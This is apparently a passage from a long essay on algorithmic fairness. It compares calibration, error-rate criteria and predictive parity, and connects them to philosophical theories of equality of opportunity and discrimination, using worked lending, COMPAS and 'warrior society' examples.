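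A gap in false positive rates also need not mean that the score predicts worse for one group. The chance that the score ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the scores of Black defendants less accurate by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the same average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell, and it matched the white rate once the chance of ranking a pair correctly had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court could therefore equalize false positive rates by using less accurate scores for Black defendants, and it would then detain some low-risk people in place of high-risk ones. A test of equalized odds would detect this, because the court would also miss many more Black reoffenders, but a test of false positive rates alone would not.

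A policy that hurts a group can even improve the group's false positive rate. If prosecutors began to pursue minor drug offences mainly among Black people, many new defendants would have a low risk of violence, and the court would release them. The number of people wrongly detained would not change, but they would be a smaller share of the Black defendants who do not reoffend.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) quotes and criticises a moral conclusion that Robert Long draws from such cases. In Long's view, people wrongly classed as dangerous can complain about the mistake, but they cannot infer from their group's false positive rate that belonging to that group put them at higher risk of it. In the lending example, the bank refuses a creditworthy applicant with a score of 40% whether that person belongs to A or B. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Long also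 argues that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk of mistakes and the harm they do in each group, so if a mistake harms members of one group more, the threshold for them should be different.

A single threshold can be unfair if the scores are poor, and calibration does not guarantee good scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black people and scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated, and the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in risky areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole districts. In the lending example, the bank could give everyone in group B a score of 50% and set the threshold at 55%, which would have left its decisions unchanged under the original scores. The new score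 would still be calibrated, but the bank would refuse all 1,200 applicants in B, including 320 with a 90% chance of repaying. A check for equal opportunity would detect this, because the true positive rate in B would drop to zero.

Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and then treating people with similar risks alike. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports the first step with a proof that, within a certain margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to applying a single threshold to people's true risks. The recommendation depends on an accurate record of outcomes, and Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that arrests may overstate offending among Black people. They also accept different thresholds in some cases, for example if lending more freely to one group would improve the distribution of wealth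 in the long run.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that equal error rates are not a requirement of fairness at all. The argument has three premises:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair algorithm can violate it.
2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate every statistical criterion in the literature except calibration within groups.

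Therefore, none of the other criteria is necessary for fairness. Hedden considers eleven in all, including demographic parity, predictive parity, equal overall accuracy and equality of both error rates in equalized odds.

In the example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms at random. Each coin is weighted and labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The table shows the results if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

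| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |

The cause is infra-marginality, because the labels in the first room are far from 0.5 and those in the second are close to it. The conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova discovered can't be the cause, because the base rates are equal. A perfectly calibrated score can therefore fail the other tests even when their theorems would allow some score to pass.

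Hedden defends the second premise by noting that the algorithm ignores the rooms and uses only the label, which is plainly the relevant information and not a proxy for the room. No other method could be expected to predict as well. To the objection that a prediction without consequences cannot treat anyone unfairly, Hedden replies that anyone who raises it already accepts that the algorithm is fair, that some beliefs about people may be morally wrong even if nobody acts on them, and that awarding prizes based on the predictions would not make them unfair.

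The argument concerns unfairness to individuals because of their group membership. Hedden does not claim that the rooms resemble races, which have a history of oppression and affect people's prospects, but a single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, even if it is artificial. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction may have unjust effects. In that case it may be better to intervene elsewhere, such as through taxes, reparations or different thresholds for different groups. Similarly, a city that introduces a congestion charge can help poor drivers by cutting their income tax instead of exempting them from the charge.

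Hedden's argument refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. But Hardt and colleagues did not make that claim. They treated unequal error rates as a reason to investigate. Hedden's case for calibration is also weaker than the case against its rivals. Calibration holds in the counterexample, but one example cannot show that fairness requires it. Hedden's only positive argument is brief and says that without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups.

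Calibration can require judging people by their group. If the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that all coins in one room had a 10% chance of heads and those in the other a 30% chance, the algorithm could be calibrated only by judging people by their room. Hedden acknowledges that this may be a dilemma, but would be inclined to give up blindness to group membership before giving up calibration.

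### Whether a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone

Hu disputes the idea that calibration makes scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. People belong to many groups at once, and a score may be calibrated for some of those groups but not for others. Hu imagines an algorithm that gives a score of 8, meant to indicate a risk of 80%, to people in eight equally large categories of race, age and sex. Among people with this score, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the predicted outcome, but only 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women do. The score is calibrated by race and by age, but that doesn't establish what an 8 means for Emily, a 20-year-old white woman.

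This is an instance of the reference class problem, an old problem in probability theory. Each person belongs to many classes in which the outcome occurs at different rates, and it is unclear which rate is that person's own probability. Inferring from calibration by race that two people's scores mean the same thing assumes that race is the right class for both. Measuring calibration in more and smaller groups, which researchers call multicalibration, reduces the problem but does not remove it. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because one can always group together the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong. Anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up the probability directly and would not need calibration.

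COMPAS has the flaw that Hu describes. Its scores are roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who trusted the scores because they are calibrated by race would still overestimate the risk that most women will reoffend.

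A defender of calibration could say that it was meant only to protect groups, or to protect individuals from unfairness because they belong to one particular group. Hu thinks that protecting groups is of little value to the person being scored. Hu's objection to the second defence is that an algorithm that combines many features does not score someone as a woman or as a Black person, and no statistic can show that a score was wrong because of one of these memberships. Hu thinks Long makes the same mistake by assuming that miscalibration, unlike unequal false positive rates, would show that people faced a higher risk because of their group.

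Hu's objection refutes the claim about individuals, but there is still a more modest reason to want calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score is miscalibrated by race, a judge who can see a defendant's race has an incentive to read the same score differently for Black and white defendants. Calibration removes that incentive only for the groups in which it holds, so somebody has to decide which groups these should be. Hu leaves open whether calibration has some other justification. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts its special status because people do not think that a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

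Benjamin Eva accepts that the choice of groups is social and political, but argues that calibration is not necessary even for the groups that matter. In his example, as Hu recounts it, an algorithm rates drivers by their credit. Among drivers it rates at 5% risk, the true risk is 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old, so it overstates the risk more for the old. Among drivers it rates at 10% risk, it errs in favour of the old. The errors cancel out, and Eva concludes that the algorithm does not systematically favour either age group.

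Eva proposes a weaker criterion called base-rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to reflect differences between their base rates. Every calibrated score satisfies it. In the lending example, the four-valued score averages 75% in A and 50% in B, which are the two groups' base rates. The criterion rules out treating one group as much riskier than another when it is not, but it conflicts with equal error rates, as McNamara's formula shows. If repayers have the same average score in both groups, and defaulters do too, the gap between the groups' averages must be smaller than the gap between their base rates unless prediction is perfect.

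Hu objects that an old driver with good credit, whom the algorithm overcharges, gains nothing from its undercharging old drivers with bad credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions the intuition behind the criterion, that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others, and many people regard this as the fair way to do it.

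### Why error rates may still matter

Several philosophers defend a role for error rates or accuracy by rejecting Hedden's demand that a criterion hold in every imaginable case. Proponents of one such reply, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, agree that equal error rates and similar criteria are not necessary for every system. But they argue that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most systems now in use, and that some criteria may be necessary for those.

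Lazar and Stone, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, explain how a criterion can depend on circumstances. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonable harm to its predictions for others. They add that when the model performs worse because of past injustice, whoever uses it reinforces that injustice. The coin example is no objection to this view, because nobody has wronged the people in the second room and nobody could predict their tosses better.

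In the lending example, the bank is right about 82.5% of applicants in A and 75% of those in B. Lazar and Stone would mainly ask why B is harder to predict and whether the bank could do better. If the bank had never bothered to collect records of rent payments, which might identify good payers in B, the lower accuracy would count against it. The lower accuracy would count against it much less if nothing more could be known about the applicants. Lazar and Stone's criterion is easier to defend than equal error rates, but an auditor needs more information than the table contains to apply it.

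David Grant uses the term "evidentiary unfairness" for a related burden on people whom a score misjudges. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay or stay out of trouble find it hard to show that they differ from others in their group. In the lending example, this affects the 180 people in B who would repay but have scores of 40% or 20%. As Long would point out, the bank treats them exactly as it treats people in A with the same scores. But 30% of B's repayers have these scores, compared with only 10% of A's, and this difference does not count as a fault under calibration. How much it matters depends on what the bank does with the score, since a mistaken refusal does more damage than a mistaken offer of advice.

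Babic and Johnson King argued in 2025 that fairness requires caring equally about each group. They look for equal care in the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because someone who cares less about a group will tolerate more mistakes at its expense. In the lending example, the bank originally makes four bad loans for every three wrongful refusals in A, but only two for every three in B. Relative to turning away good customers, the bank seems twice as worried about losing money in B as in A. COMPAS shows a similar imbalance, with about 1.5 mistaken higher-risk ratings for each mistaken low-risk rating among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants.

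Babic and Johnson King treat an unequal ratio only as prima facie evidence of unfairness, and Deborah Hellman explains why it cannot be more. In her view, fairness requires weighing the two kinds of mistake the same way for each group, but the ratio also depends on the base rate. With the four-valued score, a single threshold of 50% gives both mistakes the same weight in both groups and still produces the unequal ratios. Equalized odds does not produce equal ratios either. After the repair, the bank makes four bad loans for every nine wrongful refusals in A and four for every three in B, which reverses the imbalance. To find out whether an unequal ratio reflects a lack of care, an auditor would need to compare people just above and just below the threshold in each group.

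Fabian Beigang tries to reconcile the two sides by matching people from each group who are alike in every respect except the protected attribute, then testing for predictive parity and equalized odds among the matched people. Matching should make the base rates equal and so remove the obstacle that the theorems describe. If matched applicants in the lending example have the same score, the bank can pair 680 people from A with 680 from B, and its decisions satisfy predictive parity, equalized odds and demographic parity among them.

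The matched comparison leaves out 520 applicants from each group. All of those from A have a 90% chance of repaying. Of those from B, 130 have a 60% chance and 390 have a 40% or 20% chance. Whether it is acceptable to leave this difference out of the test depends partly on what the groups are. Beigang's method assumes that one can separate race from income, address and whatever else goes with it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such things partly make a social group what it is, so a Black and a white applicant with identical files may not be alike in the relevant way. If they are right, matching on income removes part of the disadvantage that the test was meant to detect.

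## Equality of opportunity in political philosophy and in the metric

Hardt and colleagues named their metric, equal opportunity, after a political ideal that is much older and less exact. Its supporters agree that birth should not determine how far someone can get in life, but they disagree about what a society has to equalise to prevent that. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness are inspired by political philosophy but not adequately grounded in it. Whether the name fits the metric depends on which version of the ideal one has in mind.

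The least demanding version is formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents". Anyone may compete for a desirable position, and whoever awards it must consider only relevant qualifications. Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) gives the example of a college that judges all applicants solely by academic qualifications, such as grades and test scores. The college need not consider how applicants obtained these qualifications.

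### The warrior society

In his 1962 essay *The Idea of Equality*, Bernard Williams used a thought experiment to show what formal equality leaves out. He imagined a society in which warriors have great prestige and need great physical strength. Only rich families were once allowed to supply warriors, but reformers have opened the competition to everyone. Almost all the new warriors still come from rich families, because the poor are undernourished and too weak to win.

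Suppose that 1,000 rich and 1,000 poor candidates take the test, that 300 of the rich and 30 of the poor are fit to fight, and that the test passes exactly these 330. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups and the false positive rate is zero, so the test satisfies equalized odds and therefore equal opportunity. It also satisfies predictive parity, because everyone it passes is fit. But the army takes 30% of the rich and 3% of the poor, so the test fails demographic parity, the only one it fails of the four metrics that the bank failed in the lending example.

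Under formal equality, the poor have no ground for complaint either, because the army considered only fitness. Williams thought equality of opportunity also requires that people from every section of society have an equal chance of satisfying the grounds for awarding a good (passage quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, 2009). A poor child is a tenth as likely as a rich child to grow up fit, so the army's test fails this requirement however accurate it is.

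Even formal equality, the least demanding version of the ideal, differs from the metric. It coincides with equalized odds in the warrior example only because the test is perfect. A loan lottery satisfies equalized odds but ignores everybody's qualifications. Conversely, the bank's single threshold on a calibrated score treated equally qualified people alike but violated equal opportunity.

### Talent, effort and luck

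John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), proposed a more demanding version called fair equality of opportunity. People with the same talent and willingness to use it should be equally likely to succeed, whatever social position they were born into. As Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) explain in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Rawls distinguishes a social lottery, which assigns people their starting positions, from a natural lottery, which assigns them their talents. Nobody deserves their luck in either, but fair equality of opportunity cancels only the effects of the social lottery. A separate rule, the difference principle, allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

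Suppose that talent and willingness are equally common among the rich and poor warrior candidates, so that 300 of the poor candidates would have been fit if they had eaten as well as the rich. All 300 rich candidates with this potential become warriors, but only 30 of the 300 poor ones do. A Rawlsian would object on behalf of the other 270. Better records would not help them because, unlike the misrecorded borrowers in group B, they really are unqualified.

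Luck egalitarians, whose theory Binns also draws on, object to a wider range of disadvantages. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* defines their view as the claim that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no choice of their own. Inborn talent is not a choice, so a strict luck egalitarian may object to the natural lottery as well as the social one. Luck does not always favour the group that is generally better off. In an example from the same work, an employer wants interns who speak Spanish. Every applicant could have studied it at school, but many Hispanic applicants are fluent because they speak it at home.

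Choice is hard to separate from luck, since nobody can observe how much of a candidate's strength comes from training and how much from food. The economist John Roemer proposed grouping people in the same circumstances into a "type" and measuring each person's effort by their rank within their type. If one type has generally lower results, Roemer treats this as a characteristic of the type for which no individual in it is responsible.

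*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. The women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and the men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. In the paper's model of Rawls's view, Alice should have the same prospects as Bob because they have the same number of years. In its model of Roemer's view, she should have the same prospects as Ben because each has the most education among applicants of their own gender.

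The table compares the warriors in the ways that matter to each view.

| Who becomes a warrior | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who are fit (equal opportunity) | 300 / 300 = 100% | 30 / 30 = 100% |
| Of those who would be fit if well fed (Rawls) | 300 / 300 = 100% | 30 / 300 = 10% |
| Of the strongest 300 in each group (Roemer) | 300 / 300 = 100% | 30 / 300 = 10% |
| Of all candidates (demographic parity) | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | 30 / 1,000 = 3% |

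If the army still had 330 places and followed Roemer's ranking, it would take the strongest 165 from each group. This would satisfy demographic parity but violate equal opportunity, because the army would admit all 30 fit poor candidates but only 55% of the fit rich ones. It would also make 135 unfit people warriors. A society could instead feed its poor children, which would satisfy Roemer's principle without sending unfit people into battle.

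Ranking within types measures effort only roughly. It attributes every difference between rich and poor to circumstances, and every difference among the poor to effort, even if some poor children were lucky enough to live near a well-stocked market. Finer types would reduce the second error, but somebody has to decide which circumstances should define them.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose the society raises all children in the same academies from birth. Rich and poor then have the same chance of becoming warriors, and a Rawlsian would have much less to object to. But a child with a gift for writing or carpentry still has no way to a good life, because this society rewards only warriors. Joseph Fishkin's *Bottlenecks* (2014) is about this kind of problem, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) applies his theory to algorithms.

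A bottleneck is a narrow place through which people have to pass to reach many opportunities. Fishkin judges its severity by how many people and opportunities it affects and by how strict it is (a requirement is stricter than a preference). He judges its legitimacy separately, by how well its purpose justifies it. The warrior test is as severe as a bottleneck can be, because it controls everyone's access to everything the society values and nobody can get round it. Fishkin holds that a severe bottleneck can violate equality of opportunity even if it is legitimate. His remedy is to create more routes, so that people can pursue different goals, compete less for the same few positions and face more than one authority that decides who qualifies.

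Error rates at a single bank don't measure severity. After the repair in the lending example, the bank refuses a quarter of the good payers in each group, 375 people in all. If four such banks share a model and its random draws, they all refuse the same 375 people. If their mistakes are independent, only about six good payers are refused by all four. Each bank satisfies equalized odds in both cases. Real lenders would fall between these cases, but Jain and colleagues worry that reliance on similar data and models is pushing them towards the first. They also mention employers who have used credit scores to choose staff, which makes a low score an obstacle to work as well as to borrowing.

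### Deriving the metrics from the ideal

Heidari and colleagues argue that several fairness metrics are special cases of equality of opportunity. They start from an economic model in which a person's result u depends on circumstance c, effort e and a policy φ. Here "effort" stands for everything for which one may hold the person responsible, which in the Rawlsian model includes talent. The Rawlsian condition is

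F^φ(u | c, e) = F^φ(u | c′, e),

where F is the distribution of results. It requires people who make the same effort to have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances c and c′. Roemer's condition replaces the level of effort with the person's rank π within their type:

F^φ(u | c, π) = F^φ(u | c′, π).

To apply these conditions to a classifier, Heidari and colleagues treat the model as the policy and group membership as the circumstance. They replace effort with D, the benefit a person should get based on what they are responsible for. A is the benefit the person actually gets, and U = A − D is the advantage to equalise. Different choices of A and D lead to different metrics.

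| Metric | Deserved benefit D | Actual benefit A | Version of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Recorded outcome Y | Decision Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | Decision Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | 1 if the decision is wrong, 0 if right | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity, for refusals as well as approvals | Decision Ŷ | Recorded outcome Y | Luck egalitarian |

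The derivation of equalized odds treats borrowers who would repay separately from those who would default. A borrower who would repay has D = 1, so U is 0 if the bank approves the loan and −1 if it refuses. The prospects of such borrowers are therefore equal across groups exactly when the true positive rates are equal. A borrower who would default has D = 0, and the same reasoning leads to equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity, the metric that shares its name with the ideal, requires only equal true positive rates.

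The mathematics is sound, but the moral conclusion depends on setting D equal to Y. This assumes that people with the same recorded outcome deserve the same treatment, and that people with different outcomes may deserve different treatment. The Rawlsian model also requires that circumstances do not affect D. In the warrior society they do, because Y is fitness and fitness depends on food. The perfect test gives everyone U = 0, so prospects are equal under the formula, even though 270 people with the same potential as the successful rich candidates have been left out. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that past injustice may have shaped the recorded outcomes, and they want anyone who uses equalized odds on this basis to examine the assumption first.

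The other derivations need different assumptions. Demographic parity follows if everyone deserves the same benefit. Equal accuracy follows only if getting an undeserved loan counts as the same benefit as being denied a deserved one, because both are errors. Heidari and colleagues regard this as a basic ethical flaw in the metric.

Predictive parity needs two assumptions, that the prediction shows what people deserve and that the recorded outcome is the benefit they get. Heidari and colleagues support the first with the example of drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for the risk they create whether or not they crash. Both assumptions hold in their example of an online course that predicts from students' study habits whether they will pass an exam. Passing is the benefit, students who fail must wait a year to try again, and they are responsible for how they studied. The assumptions fit lending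 much less well, because the benefit an applicant wants is the loan itself, not the recorded outcome, and a model's prediction may depend on an insecure job or a poor neighbourhood as much as on anything the applicant chose.

This derivation also uses Roemer's idea of rank loosely. Because there are only two decisions, Heidari and colleagues give everyone with a yes one rank and everyone with a no another. In the lending example, the bank approves 77.5% of group A and 45% of group B, so the person in the middle of group A gets a yes while the person in the middle of group B gets a no. Roemer would say that these two people made the same effort, but the derivation gives them different ranks. So when approval rates differ, Roemer's condition does not require predictive parity.

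Heidari and colleagues argue that equalized odds and predictive parity rest on different assumptions about what people deserve. They conclude that usually at most one set of assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, in which case there is no moral need to satisfy both metrics. This makes the theorems showing that the two metrics conflict less troubling, provided that people can agree on the assumptions. Heidari and colleagues leave the choice of assumptions to public deliberation and experts in each field.

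They also propose an alternative that follows Roemer more closely. It sets a limit on prediction error and chooses the model within that limit that gives the worst-off group the highest average benefit. They tried it on crime data from 1,994 American communities. Compared with a method that removed the gaps in over- and underprediction, theirs left larger gaps but made the disadvantaged group much better off. They invented the formulas for benefit, so the experiment only shows that closing a gap can leave the disadvantaged group much worse off than it could be, not how often this happens.

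### Fair contests and fair life chances

Khan and colleagues reject the Rawlsian derivations. Rawls's principle is about how institutions shape people's lifetime prospects, and in their view no statistic about a single decision can express it. They also deny that economists interpret Rawls as comparing absolute amounts of effort, citing the same 2009 article on French incomes from which Heidari and colleagues took their definition.

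Their own taxonomy distinguishes fair contests, in which the best-qualified person wins, from fair life chances. It also separates approaches based on what people have done from those based on what they will do.

| Version | Aim | How to pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Reward the qualifications people already have | Ignoring group membership, calibration, predictive parity |
| Formal-plus | Estimate future performance without errors that follow group lines | Equal error rates |
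| Luck egalitarian | Correct for past circumstances, then select | Ranking people within their type |
| Rawls's fair equality | Give equally talented people equal future prospects | Selection followed by extra support |

To show how the last two differ, they imagine two college applicants from different groups, each with the same rank within their own group. A luck egalitarian admits both. A Rawlsian also gives the applicant from the disadvantaged group tutoring and a scholarship, because she would otherwise have to work harder than the other to do equally well.

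"Formal-plus" is Fishkin's term for a contest that corrects a flawed test. If expensive coaching raises rich children's scores without making them better warriors, the test underestimates poor children, and Fishkin would give them bonus points to make its predictions more accurate. Khan and colleagues think the equal opportunity metric captures this idea exactly. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of methods for ordering candidates, also classifies equalized odds as formal-plus.

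This is a better fit than Rawls, but not an exact one. Error rates can differ even when a score underestimates nobody, as they did with the bank's calibrated score. Fishkin's bonus points are supposed to make predictions more accurate, but repairing the bank's decisions raised its errors from 510 to 675. The contrast between looking back and looking forward is also hard to find in the formulas, because predictive parity and equalized odds both compare the same prediction with the same later outcome. Formal-plus equality also does nothing for the poor candidates in the warrior society, because the test there makes no errors that it could correct. Khan and colleagues regard it as a rule for fair contests, not for fair life chances.

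Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, offers another classification, connecting equal opportunity with desert, the principle that people should be rewarded for their own work and not for luck. Someone who believes in desert can require equal approval rates among people who are alike in all legitimate factors. If being qualified is the only legitimate factor, the result is equal opportunity. Leben sees choosing the legitimate factors as the main challenge for this approach.

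These disagreements arise because equal opportunity compares people with Y = 1, and its formula is the same whether Y = 1 stands for talent, present qualifications or past effort. A reader who takes Y = 1 to mean talent will interpret the metric as Rawlsian, while one who takes it to mean qualifications will interpret it as requiring a fair contest. In lending, Y = 1 means only that someone repays, which depends on talent, qualifications, effort and luck.

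### The narrow, middle and broad views

Hardt, Barocas and Narayanan later described three views of equality of opportunity in *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of their textbook. The narrow view requires decision makers to treat people alike if they are currently similar in the respects that matter for the task. The broad view requires society to give people of similar ability and ambition similar chances of success throughout their lives, for instance by funding schools in poor and rich districts equally well. The middle view, like the narrow one, applies to individual decisions, but it asks decision makers to discount differences that result from past injustice or misfortune.

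Texas comes close to the middle view by guaranteeing places at its public universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class. This rule works much like Roemer's ranking, with the school as the type.

The views also differ on who pays for equality of opportunity. Under the narrow view, better selection serves the decision maker's own goals, so Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan do not count it as a cost. Under the middle view, the decision maker pays but may pass the cost on, and under the broad view, taxpayers pay. This difference matters to the incentive argument for the metric because Hardt and colleagues wanted lenders to bear the cost of poor prediction.

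The textbook matches each view with a rough statistical counterpart. The narrow view corresponds to the rule that similar people should get similar decisions, and the broad view corresponds to demographic parity. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan list equal error rates under the middle view, but conclude that this criterion reflects something of both the narrow and middle views and has no direct connection to any single moral principle. They find it the hardest of the main criteria to tie rigorously to a moral idea, even though Hardt helped name it.

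Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue from base rates that the metric belongs near the middle view. If ability and ambition average out across large groups, a large difference in base rates suggests that circumstances have held one group back. Wrongful refusals then add to that group's burden and may help keep it behind. They therefore treat a high rate of such refusals as a reason to investigate, though not as proof that a system perpetuates inequality.

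The argument works for the lending example, where wrongful refusals fall more heavily on group B, but not for the warriors. The army refuses no fit candidate, so the measured burden on the poor is zero, yet under the middle view the army should discount the effects of hunger. Equal error rates can serve the middle view only by limiting the extra harm that mistakes do, because they do not discount the effects of anything that happened before the test.

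### What a single decision maker owes

The army could answer that it has met its obligations, because it did not starve the poor and it chose the fittest candidates without error. On the narrow view, an employer that hires only people with the training a job requires is blameless even if it hires far more from one group than from another. Any injustice happened earlier, and the duty to correct it belongs to the government, which can tax the rich and feed the poor. An institution that tries to correct earlier injustice itself can also hurt the people it means to help. Unfit warriors may die in battle, and when the bank raised group B's true positive rate to 90%, the extra defaults lowered the group's average credit score. On this defence, it is a merit of equal error rates that they test only the decision maker's own conduct.

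The past and the test are often connected, although the defence assumes they are separate. Khan and colleagues describe a "before" problem and an "after" problem with formally fair contests. Before the contest, privileged people turn their advantages into qualifications. Afterwards, the winners get experience and training that help them win again. Elizabeth Anderson calls the combined effect "discrimination laundering". In the warrior society, this year's warriors become rich and feed their children well, so the army's choices help produce the difference in fitness that it later treats as given. A lender does something similar when repaying one loan improves a borrower's chance of getting the next.

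The choice of qualifications is not neutral either. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that merit is less objective than people often assume, because employers decide what makes a good employee and people need opportunities to develop the talents employers reward. Green draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's idea of substantive equality, which replaces the rule of treating like cases alike with a test of historical disadvantage. Under that test, decision makers cannot defend a decision just by showing that they treated equally qualified people equally.

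The reply does not show that every decision maker has the same obligations. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan admit that the middle view, taken to its logical conclusion, could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it. They find the view more persuasive where the decision maker can help people acquire what they lack. A university can offer summer courses to students from poor schools, and an employer can train new staff, though it may lose its investment if they leave. The division of labour is also a weaker excuse if the government is not doing its part, because the people who lost out would then have no one to help them.

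The army is well placed to help because it can feed and train recruits. Suppose it keeps its 330 warriors and also admits 100 of the strongest unfit poor candidates to a training programme. If an auditor counts admission to the programme as a positive decision, the false positive rate rises to about 10% among the poor and stays at zero among the rich. Equal opportunity still holds, but the army now violates equalized odds, which it satisfied when it gave those candidates no help.

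## Binns's argument that a fairness metric takes sides in a dispute about equality

People who have tried to match equal error rates with a version of equality of opportunity have reached different answers. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, gives a general reason to expect such disagreement. He argues that when computer scientists speak of fairness, they draw on ideals of equality, and that egalitarians have never agreed on what those ideals require.

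### The argument in steps

The paper is a survey of philosophical debates and has no numbered premises, but one can reconstruct its main line of argument like this:

1. If an algorithm's unequal decisions are wrong, something explains why.
2. Two common accounts of discrimination place the wrong in the decision maker's mind or in a failure to treat people as individuals, and neither fits algorithms well.
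3. "Fairness" in machine learning is therefore best understood as a placeholder for various egalitarian concerns.
4. Egalitarians disagree about what equality requires, and the answer may vary with the setting.
5. Different metrics suit different answers, and when base rates differ, a decision maker can seldom satisfy them all.
6. So nobody can choose a metric without taking a side.

Binns argues directly for the claims about discrimination, "fairness" as a placeholder term, and disagreement among egalitarians. He also says that conflicts between metrics force hard choices, and that competing definitions rest on different assumptions. The opening premise and the conclusion are reconstructions, because he takes the premise for granted and never states the conclusion in this form.

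### Whether theories of discrimination fit algorithms

As recently as 2010, few philosophers had written about what makes discrimination wrong, according to a remark by Moreau quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Binns considers several accounts, including those of Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon and Annabelle Lever, who in his reading explain the wrong by the decision maker's hostility towards one group or preference for another. A model has no such attitudes. The bank in the lending example refuses more of group B's good payers, but it may only have trained a model on its records.

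Binns allows for exceptions when developers build a bias into a system on purpose or negligently overlook one, or when a model learns from the past decisions of prejudiced officials. In other cases, people who hold these accounts can still object to an algorithm's decisions, but they would have to call the wrong something other than discrimination.

On a different account, it is objectionable to judge people by generalisations about groups. Binns gives the example of an employer who rejects a smoker because smokers are, let us suppose, less productive on average. Models make such generalisations by design. For example, using the four-valued score from the discussion of calibration, the bank refuses all 240 applicants in group B who have a 40% chance of repaying, although 96 of them would have repaid.

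Binns doubts that generalising can be what makes discrimination wrong. If it were, rejecting smokers would be as discriminatory as rejecting women. Generalising may also be unavoidable. The philosopher Frederick Schauer points out that an employer who tests every applicant still has to generalise from test scores to performance at work, and some people who fail the test would have done the job well. People may object to imprecise generalisation rather than to generalisation itself, in which case the remedy is to predict better where the improvement is worth the resources it takes.

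Other accounts fit algorithms more easily, and they are the main challenge to this part of the argument. Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people and the discriminator has the power to put them down. According to *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the wrong does not depend on how the victims feel. It also does not require hostility. Reinhardt applies the account to algorithms in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*

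Benjamin Eidelson holds that wrongful discrimination fails to respect someone's standing as a person. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) extends this to automated decisions through the idea of wrongful generalisations, which give evidence the wrong weight. On this view a bank may generalise, but it might wrong an applicant by relying on their neighbourhood and ignoring years of on-time rent payments. Schauer's point does not refute that complaint, because the complaint is about how the bank generalises.

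Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a simpler explanation, that discrimination is bad when it leaves its victims worse off. *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) argues that fair machine learning fits this harm-based account better than accounts based on disrespect. One reason is that some people consider it disrespectful to represent a person by numbers at all, which would rule out machine learning. Unlike accounts based on disrespect, the harm-based account also treats discrimination in someone's favour the same way as discrimination against someone. When the bank repaired its decisions to satisfy equalized odds, 155 people in group A lost their loans because of their group. That counts against the repair on the harm-based account, but it may not on an account based on disrespect, since the bank did not treat them as inferior.

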